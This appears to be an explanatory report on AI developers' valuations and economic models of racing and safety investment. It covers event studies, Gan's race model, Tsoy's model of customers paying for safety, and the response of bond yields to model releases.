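# Do investors reward speed over caution in frontier AI?

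## How AI developers are valued and how a price could reward speed or caution

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few of these companies can pay for that work out of their own earnings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in 2026 and still made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Most developers therefore depend on investors, who set a price for the whole company, called its valuation. If that price rises when a developer releases models quickly and falls when it holds a model back for safety, managers who need capital have a financial reason to hurry. If investors fear accidents enough, the price could reward caution instead.

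### What a valuation is

In finance theory a company is worth the cash its owners can expect from it, with distant cash counting for less than near cash. Write CF₁, CF₂ and so on for the cash expected in each coming year after the company has paid for its own growth, and r for the yearly return that investors demand for bearing the risk (the cost of capital). The value is then

V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

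Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, this way two days after the company filed its prospectus. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) bases the valuation on revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk. In his base case, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*, revenue is $1 trillion in 2036, the operating margin is 27.5%, each dollar of capital invested produces three dollars of revenue, and the cost of capital is 9.74%. At that rate, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 39 cents today. He valued the shareholders' stake at $1.475 trillion.

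Small changes to such inputs can change the valuation greatly. Damodaran values the stake at $4.04 trillion in his best case and at minus $373 billion in his worst, where revenue reaches only $200 billion and the company does not survive. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reported that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to all such valuations because nobody knows the inputs for an industry this young, even if the arithmetic is flawless. With estimates this far apart, nobody can work out from a valuation how much of it safety work added or took away. Price changes around news with a known date are better evidence.

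Bankers and fund managers often skip the long forecast and multiply a measure of revenue by the ratio at which similar listed companies trade. Damodaran calls this pricing, as opposed to valuing, and expected it to govern the share sales of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) described investors working from Anthropic's projected revenue for 2028, roughly $190 billion to $200 billion, compared with a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $47 billion. The comparison companies in a Reuters report carried by Euronext included SpaceX, at 41.6 times its expected 2026 revenue, and the software company Palantir, at 53 times.

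At a multiple of 41.6, each extra billion dollars of expected revenue adds $41.6 billion to a developer's valuation. A model that sells well soon after release raises the valuation immediately, while three more months of testing can only lower it, because avoiding an accident adds no revenue. Investors who price this way may favour speed even if they have no view on safety.

### How private and public prices come about

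In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a small group of invited investors at a negotiated price. That price multiplied by the company's total number of shares is its valuation. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that investors had offered OpenAI $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 1 December OpenAI was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. The round had not closed, so the $1.25 trillion was still an asking price.

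A private AI developer has no official price between funding rounds. Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The next official figure came in November with its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. The change between the two figures combines the effects of every model release, security incident and shift in market mood in those six months, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

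Shares on a stock exchange trade all day, so their price can respond to news within minutes. Even for a listed company, the valuation depends on which shares are counted. The Paypers put Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding and $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that options and convertible securities could create. A comparison between two developers is misleading unless it uses the same count for both.

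### Which developers have a market price

As of early December 2026, investors can trade shares in these developers:

- Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so news about one AI model touches a small part of what a shareholder owns.
- SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and joined the Nasdaq exchange in June, according to UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger*. The German investor site AktienCheck, in *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026), gives its AI division $7.6 billion of the group's $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue. The division also rents out computing power, so its sales are a poor guide to how Grok is doing.
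- Anthropic, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, when it sold shares at $83 each.
- Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January, as The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* reports. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi trade there too, but building models is one activity among many for them.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called Anthropic the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company. That is true only if Z.AI and MiniMax don't count as frontier companies, which depends on how one defines the frontier. These three companies are the most useful on the list for studying prices because their shares are close to a pure bet on AI models.

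OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and EconoTimes reports that the IPO is planned for the first half of that year. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun are also private. The Business Times reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are aiming to go public in early 2027.

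Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, Khaleej Times reports. A strong new Claude model therefore raises the value of Google's stake, while also threatening Google's own products, and Alphabet's share price reflects the net effect.

### What speed and caution mean for a price

Speed means releasing a model early and using computing power ("compute") to make models more capable. Caution means testing for longer, delaying a release, restricting who may use a model, and devoting compute and staff time to safety. The two compete for the same resources. Damodaran notes that a shortage of compute helped slow Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. During a shortage, chips running safety tests are not available to serve customers.

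It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company delayed a model out of caution. The company may have found a danger, been disappointed by the model, or lacked the chips to serve it, and it can cite danger in all three cases. In this report, "safety delay" therefore means a delay that the developer attributed to safety or security, whether or not that was the real reason.

Some costs of caution already appear in valuations. Damodaran assumed that three quarters of Anthropic's revenue would come from premium models with margins near 40% and the rest from cheap ones with margins near 10%, for an average of 32.5%. He lowered this to 27.5% to allow for regulation, a difference of $50 billion a year on $1 trillion of revenue. When he later assumed more expensive compute and a heavier regulatory burden, his estimate of the company's value fell by roughly $100 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's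 *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, which does not separate the two causes. Governments impose these regulatory costs, but voluntary testing would reduce profit in the same way.

Caution can also add value, by making it likelier that the company survives to earn later profits. Take an invented developer that earns $100 million every year, whose investors demand 10%, and which runs a 2% chance each year of an accident that ends the business before that year's profit arrives. Its value is

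100 × 0.98 / (0.10 + 0.02) = $817 million.

Suppose that extra testing delays all profits by a year, with no risk of ruin in the meantime, and halves the yearly chance of ruin to 1%. Once profits start, the company is worth 100 × 0.99 / (0.10 + 0.01) = $900 million. Waiting a year reduces that to 900 / 1.10 = $818 million, which leaves the owners almost exactly as well off as they would be without the extra testing. They would lose money if rivals took customers during the delay, and gain if testing reduced the risk further.

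The value is $817 million whether the accident only bankrupts the developer or also injures a million strangers, because the calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The added risk of catastrophe that one developer's speed imposes on everyone else is a hazard externality. The owners can lose only what they invested, so Damodaran's minus $373 billion could never be a share price.

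Market discipline is pressure from investors, lenders, insurers or customers that makes risky conduct costly to a firm. Lenders can apply more of it than shareholders, because a lender gains nothing extra if the firm does very well but loses a great deal if it fails. Market discipline works only to the extent that the danger threatens the money of those applying the pressure.

Whether investors reward speed over caution depends on three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether prices respond to speed and caution. Share prices around releases, incidents and delays bear on this. The second is whether developers respond to prices. A fall in the share price might not sway a founder with firm voting control, and a company might rush out of rivalry or conviction without any pressure from investors, so the evidence has to come from what companies write, promise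 and do. The third is whether prices include losses to outsiders, which depends mostly on who would have to pay after a disaster. If prices covered only the harm that the company itself would suffer, there would be too little safety for everyone else, even if investors rewarded caution generously and managers followed them.

### How to measure a price reaction

The standard tool for the question about prices is the event study, a test of whether a security's price moved unusually around a dated piece of news. Three economists at the consultancy Brattle Group, Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual steps. The analyst takes a stretch of earlier trading and estimates by regression how the share normally moves with the market, often adding an index of its industry. In the version with the market alone, the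 regression gives two numbers: alpha, the share's average daily drift, and beta, the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. On the day of the news,

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return).

News can leak early and investors can react late, so the analyst adds up the abnormal returns over a few days and compares the total with the share's normal volatility over the same number of days. That volatility is the usual daily spread of abnormal returns (their standard deviation) times the square root of the number of days. A total more than about twice that size, in either direction, would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty.

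Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion announces a safety delay. Its alpha is 0.02%, its beta is 1.3, and its daily abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.8%.

| Day | Actual return | Market return | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | −0.20% | +0.10% | +0.15% | −0.35% |
| Day of the news | −4.00% | −1.00% | −1.28% | −2.72% |
| After the news | +0.50% | +0.60% | +0.80% | −0.30% |
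| Total | | | | −3.37% |

Normal volatility here is 1.8% × √3, or 3.12%, so the abnormal loss of 3.37% is only 1.08 times normal. That loss is about $51 billion, but it is not statistically distinguishable from noise. It would have to exceed $90 billion to be significant. A finding of "no significant reaction" to a single delay is therefore weak evidence that investors did not mind.

Some real share-price moves are too large for any plausible beta to explain. MiniMax rose 19.14% in one day in early December on rumours about a new model, while Hong Kong's main index fell 0.56%, according to Leung (2026) in *MiniMax surges 19% on new model buzz, Hong Kong stocks slip*. It is less certain that the rumours caused the rise, because MiniMax was also about to join a major share index, as AktienCheck reported that week in *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), and funds that track an index have to buy its new members.

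Such a rival explanation is a confounder, and AI shares have had many. SpaceX fell 7.69% on 20 November 2026. AktienCheck, in *SpaceX-Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis*, gave three causes: a sell-off in which the Nasdaq lost more than 5%, the interest on $44 billion of new debt, and talk of a merger with Tesla. If SpaceX's beta were 1, the market's fall would explain about two thirds of the drop. Subtracting the market's return removes the effect of the sell-off, but it cannot separate the effect of the debt from that of the merger talk. Anthropic's shares dropped 8.5% the same day, and anyone attributing that to Anthropic's own actions would first have to subtract the effect of the same sell-off.

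The event being studied can also move the benchmark used to measure its effect. When Intel disclosed a manufacturing delay in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose. Johannesson and colleagues note that AMD's rise would inflate an industry index that included it, so the model would predict too high a return for Intel and exaggerate the damage. A safety delay at one AI developer could similarly lift its rivals' shares, and investors would seem to punish caution more than they did. If the delay instead made investors nervous about every developer, the index would fall too, and the measured reaction would be too small. The remedies Johannesson and colleagues list include leaving affected competitors out of the index, using the market alone as the benchmark, and looking at prices within the day.

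More events would reduce the effect of random noise. If nine unrelated delays produced the average loss in the table, the yardstick for that average would shrink to a third, 1.04%, and the loss would stand out clearly. But few developers have shares to study, and their announcements tend to come close together. Nine delays in one volatile month provide much less information than nine spread over years. Anthropic had traded for only eleven days by 4 December, too few to estimate a normal pattern, and its first year may be rough. In a study of 32 of the largest IPOs by the financial firm Truist, cited in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), more than half the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. With so few cases, an analyst can also try different windows and benchmarks until one passes the test, and about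 one in twenty will pass by luck.

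## Economic models of racing and of paying for safety

Economists have built two kinds of model of how competition affects AI safety, with opposite results. In racing models, developers compete to reach some level of capability first, and competition makes them take more risk than they would if they decided jointly. In models of safety investment, developers sell to businesses that lose money when an AI model misbehaves, and competition gives those businesses a reason to pay for safer AI models. Neither kind includes a stock market, but both show what would be profitable, and valuations would reflect that if investors made the same calculations.

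### Two developers and a month's delay

An example with invented numbers illustrates the racing argument. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1,000, and each has an even chance of winning, so each company is worth 500. If only one delays its model by a month, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%, which costs it 50. The delay also takes 1 percentage point off the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy both companies. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing 500 is worth 5 to each developer. If both delay, the odds stay even and the risk falls by 2 points, so each gains 10.

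| Value of a developer that | if its rival carries on | if its rival also delays |
|---|---|---|
| carries on | 500 | 555 |
| delays | 455 | 510 |

A developer is worth 45 more if it carries on than if it delays, whatever its rival does. Both therefore carry on and are worth 500 each, although each would be worth 510 if both delayed. A month's delay by one developer alone would raise its value only if it cut risk by more than 10 points, while a joint delay raises both developers' values however small the reduction.

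If investors valued the companies this way, a delay by one company alone would lower its valuation by 9% and raise its rival's by 11%, while a joint delay would raise both by 2%. A fall in a company's share price after a safety delay therefore does not prove that investors ignore catastrophe. The investors in this model correctly account for the danger to their own money, but they lose more from the company falling behind than they gain from the reduced danger.

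### Gan's model of the race

The example assumes how much one month changes the risk and the odds of winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives both amounts from assumptions about how AI research works. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

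**Capability.** Each developer divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Call the capability research share x and total compute K, which doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, at the rate

speed of capability = φ(F) × √(xK).

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period as AI systems increasingly help with the work. The square root means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1, because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more compute.

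A developer that uses 5% of its compute for safety research adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge S every month. This knowledge keeps growing even if capability research pauses.

**Hazard.** The monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of that capability. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. If H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability.

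Slowing down lets a developer reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also lengthens the exposure to danger at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month". At a 50% research share, this value is 8.3%, meaning that a month's delay lowers H by 0.083. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and no developer in the model would slow down.

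In Gan's model, three developers compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. They share the other half equally, whoever wins. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

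**The hazard externality.** A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. Each one's research produces a third of the industry's hazard, so when one developer waits a month, H falls by a third of the value of a month. All three benefit equally, but the developer that waits counts only its own benefit. Against that it sets two costs: 0.25% for receiving its profits a month later, and 2.5% for worse odds of winning the prize. It waits only if

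value of a month ÷ 3 > 0.25% + 2.5%,

that is, if the value of a month exceeds 8.25%. Now suppose a common rule sets one research share for everybody. A month's delay then brings each developer the full value of a month, nobody loses ground, and the only cost is the 0.25%. Racing developers therefore demand 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as they would under a common rule.

### What the model finds

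Gan compares the race with a common rule and with two hypothetical cases that each remove one of the two forces. The 37-month figure in the table comes from his formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
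| Race without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If developers already counted the full hazard they cause, the risk would be 33%, and ending the contest would then contribute only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%, and 91% is the top of the range. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard in effect gives every advantage of speed, including winning the prize, three times its proper weight.

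The common rule almost completely halts capability research for nearly six years. Progress continues at a share of 0.06% only because compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. A less extreme rule, which delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, leaves the risk at 47%.

Adding competitors makes the race worse. Two developers would spend 11% of their compute on capability research and run a 53% risk. Four would spend 95%, all the compute not used for safety research, and run an 81% risk. Publishing all capability findings immediately would have the opposite effect. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's models, adding to a hazard that the developer takes fully into account. Developers would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real open-source releases come late and leave some research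 private.

Even the common rule serves only the developers' owners, because it leaves out losses to everyone else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. Avoiding a 1% risk of ruin is worth about $15 billion to the owners of a company worth $1.475 trillion, Damodaran's base value for Anthropic. In most of the cases Jones considers, society could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

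### One developer's restraint and the White House Accord

A single cautious developer achieves little in Gan's model. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. The cautious developer almost eliminates its own contribution to the hazard, but the other two still contribute. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one developer could make its rivals speed up.

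Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a company that keeps every promise still gains just as much from being a month earlier.

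Audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. Racing developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1%. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but developers would again speed up and the risk would end at 66%.

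Gan probably overstates how strongly developers would respond. A split of 25% for safety and 75% for capability leaves no compute for customers, which developers in the model accept because serving customers earns them nothing. Real companies need revenue from customers, and their investors watch it closely. The more basic point, that an audit of safety procedures leaves the reward for arriving first unchanged, does not depend on this.

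### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Both figures are the group's judgments. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be for an assumed race to make financial sense, rather than predicting a race.

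The answer depends heavily on that strength. If the market rewarded a head start half as much, developers would spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it rewarded a head start twice as much, they would spend 95% and the risk would be 81%. Gan does not estimate κ from market data, so the model cannot show how much investors or customers reward being early.

Assuming a lower risk also changes which force matters more. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the difference if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, averaging 44%, so the hazard externality explains more than half. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model no longer fits, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed 50%. In surveys that Gan cites,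 AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, so the figure for Gan's scenario should be higher.

The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so speeding through it avoids more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, no value of κ makes 50% the best choice for a developer whose rivals spend 50% on capability research. The developer would do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as it can. If κ stays at 0.075, developers still race, spending the maximum of 95%.

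The most doubtful assumption is how quickly extra time reduces risk. Gan sets this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. He takes the 40% from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime in which assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and applies it to a pause. If the risk after such a pause stayed above about 49%, the fit would fail again. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says that he checked all of its output. His qualitative result, that competing developers go faster than they would under a common rule, is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

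### Other models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of an AI race in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it. In both models, competitors differ in capability, safety precautions slow them down, and a disaster may follow if the winner was careless. When one competitor cuts safety to improve its chances of winning, the others have a reason to do the same.

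The 2016 model also introduced "enmity", which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with no enmity is as happy with a rival's win as with its own, so it has no reason to cut corners on safety. Gan's prize plays a similar role. By the same reasoning, a fund that owns shares in every developer should care less than a founder does about which one wins.

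*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with deploying later. In the two-developer example, this would be like removing the 5 that a developer gains from lower risk when it alone delays, because its rival would cause the same danger anyway. The conclusion is much weaker if one developer's restraint lowers the total risk, as it does in Gan's model. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a developer can make itself safer by slowing down while others continue.

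*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limited budget, which each firm divides between speed and safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they continue to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Heavy investment in a race is therefore weak evidence that the companies in it expect to gain from the outcome. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either more or less dangerous when it arrives. By that reasoning, a high valuation, which lets a developer raise more money, would speed up the race without necessarily making AGI more dangerous.

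Competition looks hard to escape in all of this work except Gan's comparison cases. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves without government help. Their two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, whereas Gan's developers fix their research share at the start and so cannot respond when a rival breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. A catastrophe, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm moves above the threshold.

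A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing gains 1 − g of extra capability per unit of time compared with "pacing", which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, averaged in a suitable way over a future race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last. The extra profit from growing together is worth more than the danger costs.
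- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing cannot last. The danger costs more than everything a firm gains from its own extra speed, so it slows down even if its rival does not.
- Between the two, either outcome can sustain itself, and both firms would do better by pacing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, between the two, where a slightly more advanced firm slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the firm that slowed earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. So in this middle range, a pause could raise or lower a company's valuation, depending on whether investors expect rivals to follow.

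Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's progress only when a model comes out, one of them can race in secret and keep its lead even after the other finds out and retaliates. Within part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between internal development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. The White House Accord may therefore have a benefit that Gan's model cannot capture, although Gan notes that the companies do not have to publish their audit results. The main weakness of Fudenberg and Koh's optimism is that their model assumes safety improves at a fixed rate without anybody paying for it.

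### Customers who pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who would pay for safety. In its model, one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. The paper's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine. The provider loses nothing when this happens.

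The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. An agency's cost per booking is

cost = a + b/n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents at the lowest level of training, and β is how quickly training reduces it. An agency's own data counts in full towards n, while the provider's counts for less because it fits the agency's business less closely.

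If a = $4, b = $20 and β = 0.5, a booking costs $4 + $20/√100 = $6 with 100 training examples, $5 with 400, and $4.20 with 10,000. Each fourfold increase in data halves the remaining cost of accidents, so early examples reduce costs far more than later ones. An agency that handles a million bookings, pays $10 per example and gets no extra safety training from the provider minimizes its total cost with 10,000 examples. These cost $100,000 and leave $200,000 in accident costs. More training would cost more than it saves, so the agency stops there even though some accidents still happen.

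The provider also has a reason to invest in safety, even though accidents cost it nothing directly. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, and the fee divides that extra value between them and the provider according to their bargaining power. One safety programme at the provider can serve every agency. If there are enough agencies, the provider may do so much safety work that the agencies do none.

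But the provider pays the full cost of its safety work and receives only part of the benefit. A programme might cost $600,000 and save ten agencies $100,000 each, for a net gain of $400,000 across the industry. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it collects $500,000, loses $100,000 and does not go ahead. The agencies would be willing to cover that loss together, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has made its decision. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a subsidy to the provider could help solve it.

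Competition among the agencies, by contrast, raises safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Firms in Gan's model also try to take business from one another, but they do it by going faster, because safety takes time. In Tsoy's model, safety training lowers costs and never delays a product or makes it less useful. Fierce competition can still reduce safety in Tsoy's model, because it lowers profits and each business then has less to gain from cutting its costs.

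Tsoy's main model has a single provider, but real frontier developers compete. He argues that competition between providers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, but he does not model a race to release better models. He also finds that moving existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would charge the agencies for it. The model is theoretical, so measuring how much customers actually pay for safety would require evidence from real sales.

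Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, and his method could not easily include it. His cost formula describes frequent errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to which such a formula could be fitted. His approximations also require accident costs to be small compared with what the businesses earn. Most importantly, the businesses buying AI have different incentives when the risk is catastrophic. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds, but it would bear only a tiny part of the cost of a catastrophe and could not prevent one by switching suppliers.

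The same developer can therefore behave as both Gan and Tsoy describe, spending heavily to prevent errors its customers notice while shortening its tests for catastrophic ones. Some safety work, such as making models follow instructions more reliably, may reduce both kinds of error, in which case customers would unintentionally pay for some protection against catastrophe.

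## What share and bond prices do when new models are released

The release of a new model gives investors news, on a known date, about how fast AI is advancing and which developer is ahead. If investors reward speed, prices should move around release dates, and economists have looked for such movements in both shares and bonds. Bond yields help show how investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, while share prices show which companies they expect to gain or lose.

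### Bond yields around thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* A share's price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they put more value on all future income. A government bond makes fixed payments, so a change in its price mostly reflects how much investors value future income. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it today and holding it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises.

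The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model. Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders get early access to models. The testing organisation METR received GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

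Plenty of other news moved bond yields in those three years, and the periods around the releases overlap because 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025. To handle the overlap, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to estimate a separate effect for each day before and after a release, then add up these effects. They compare the total with totals for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as extreme as the real one would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The figure is 8% in a second test, which keeps the real spacing of the releases and shifts the yield data instead. For a window of 30 days on either side, the figures are 13% and 15%, so the evidence for an average effect is only moderate.

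The evidence is stronger when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news from bad. They check whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. A result that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. The falls remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises and market volatility, and when they looked at each year separately. Yields still fell when they left out two or three releases, although leaving out some combinations made the result statistically insignificant.

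### Why yields fell when theory says they should rise

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2026) predict that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in the future or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract savings.

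A simplified form of the model in Andrews and Farboodi's appendix shows the logic:

real yield ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome − an allowance for uncertainty.

The extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that investments no longer matter. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 2 and expected growth is 1.5%, the real yield is 4%, ignoring uncertainty. It rises to 11% if investors come to expect 5% growth, and to 6% if they instead come to expect a 2% annual chance of extinction.

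Real yields fell when new models were released, and they fell most when forecasters thought general AI had come closer. Taken literally, the economic model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these numbers look surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

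A smaller perceived risk of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, even within the model. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would both be worthless after an extinction, so a change in that risk should not affect their relative price, but that price did move for long maturities.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations of how yields could fall while investors expect faster growth. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, argues that AI may enrich shareholders while the people whose savings set bond prices expect to become poorer, and so save more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, proposes that the gains go to rich households, which save much of any extra wealth and so push up the price of safe assets. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve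 the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against a US government default barely changed around most of the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

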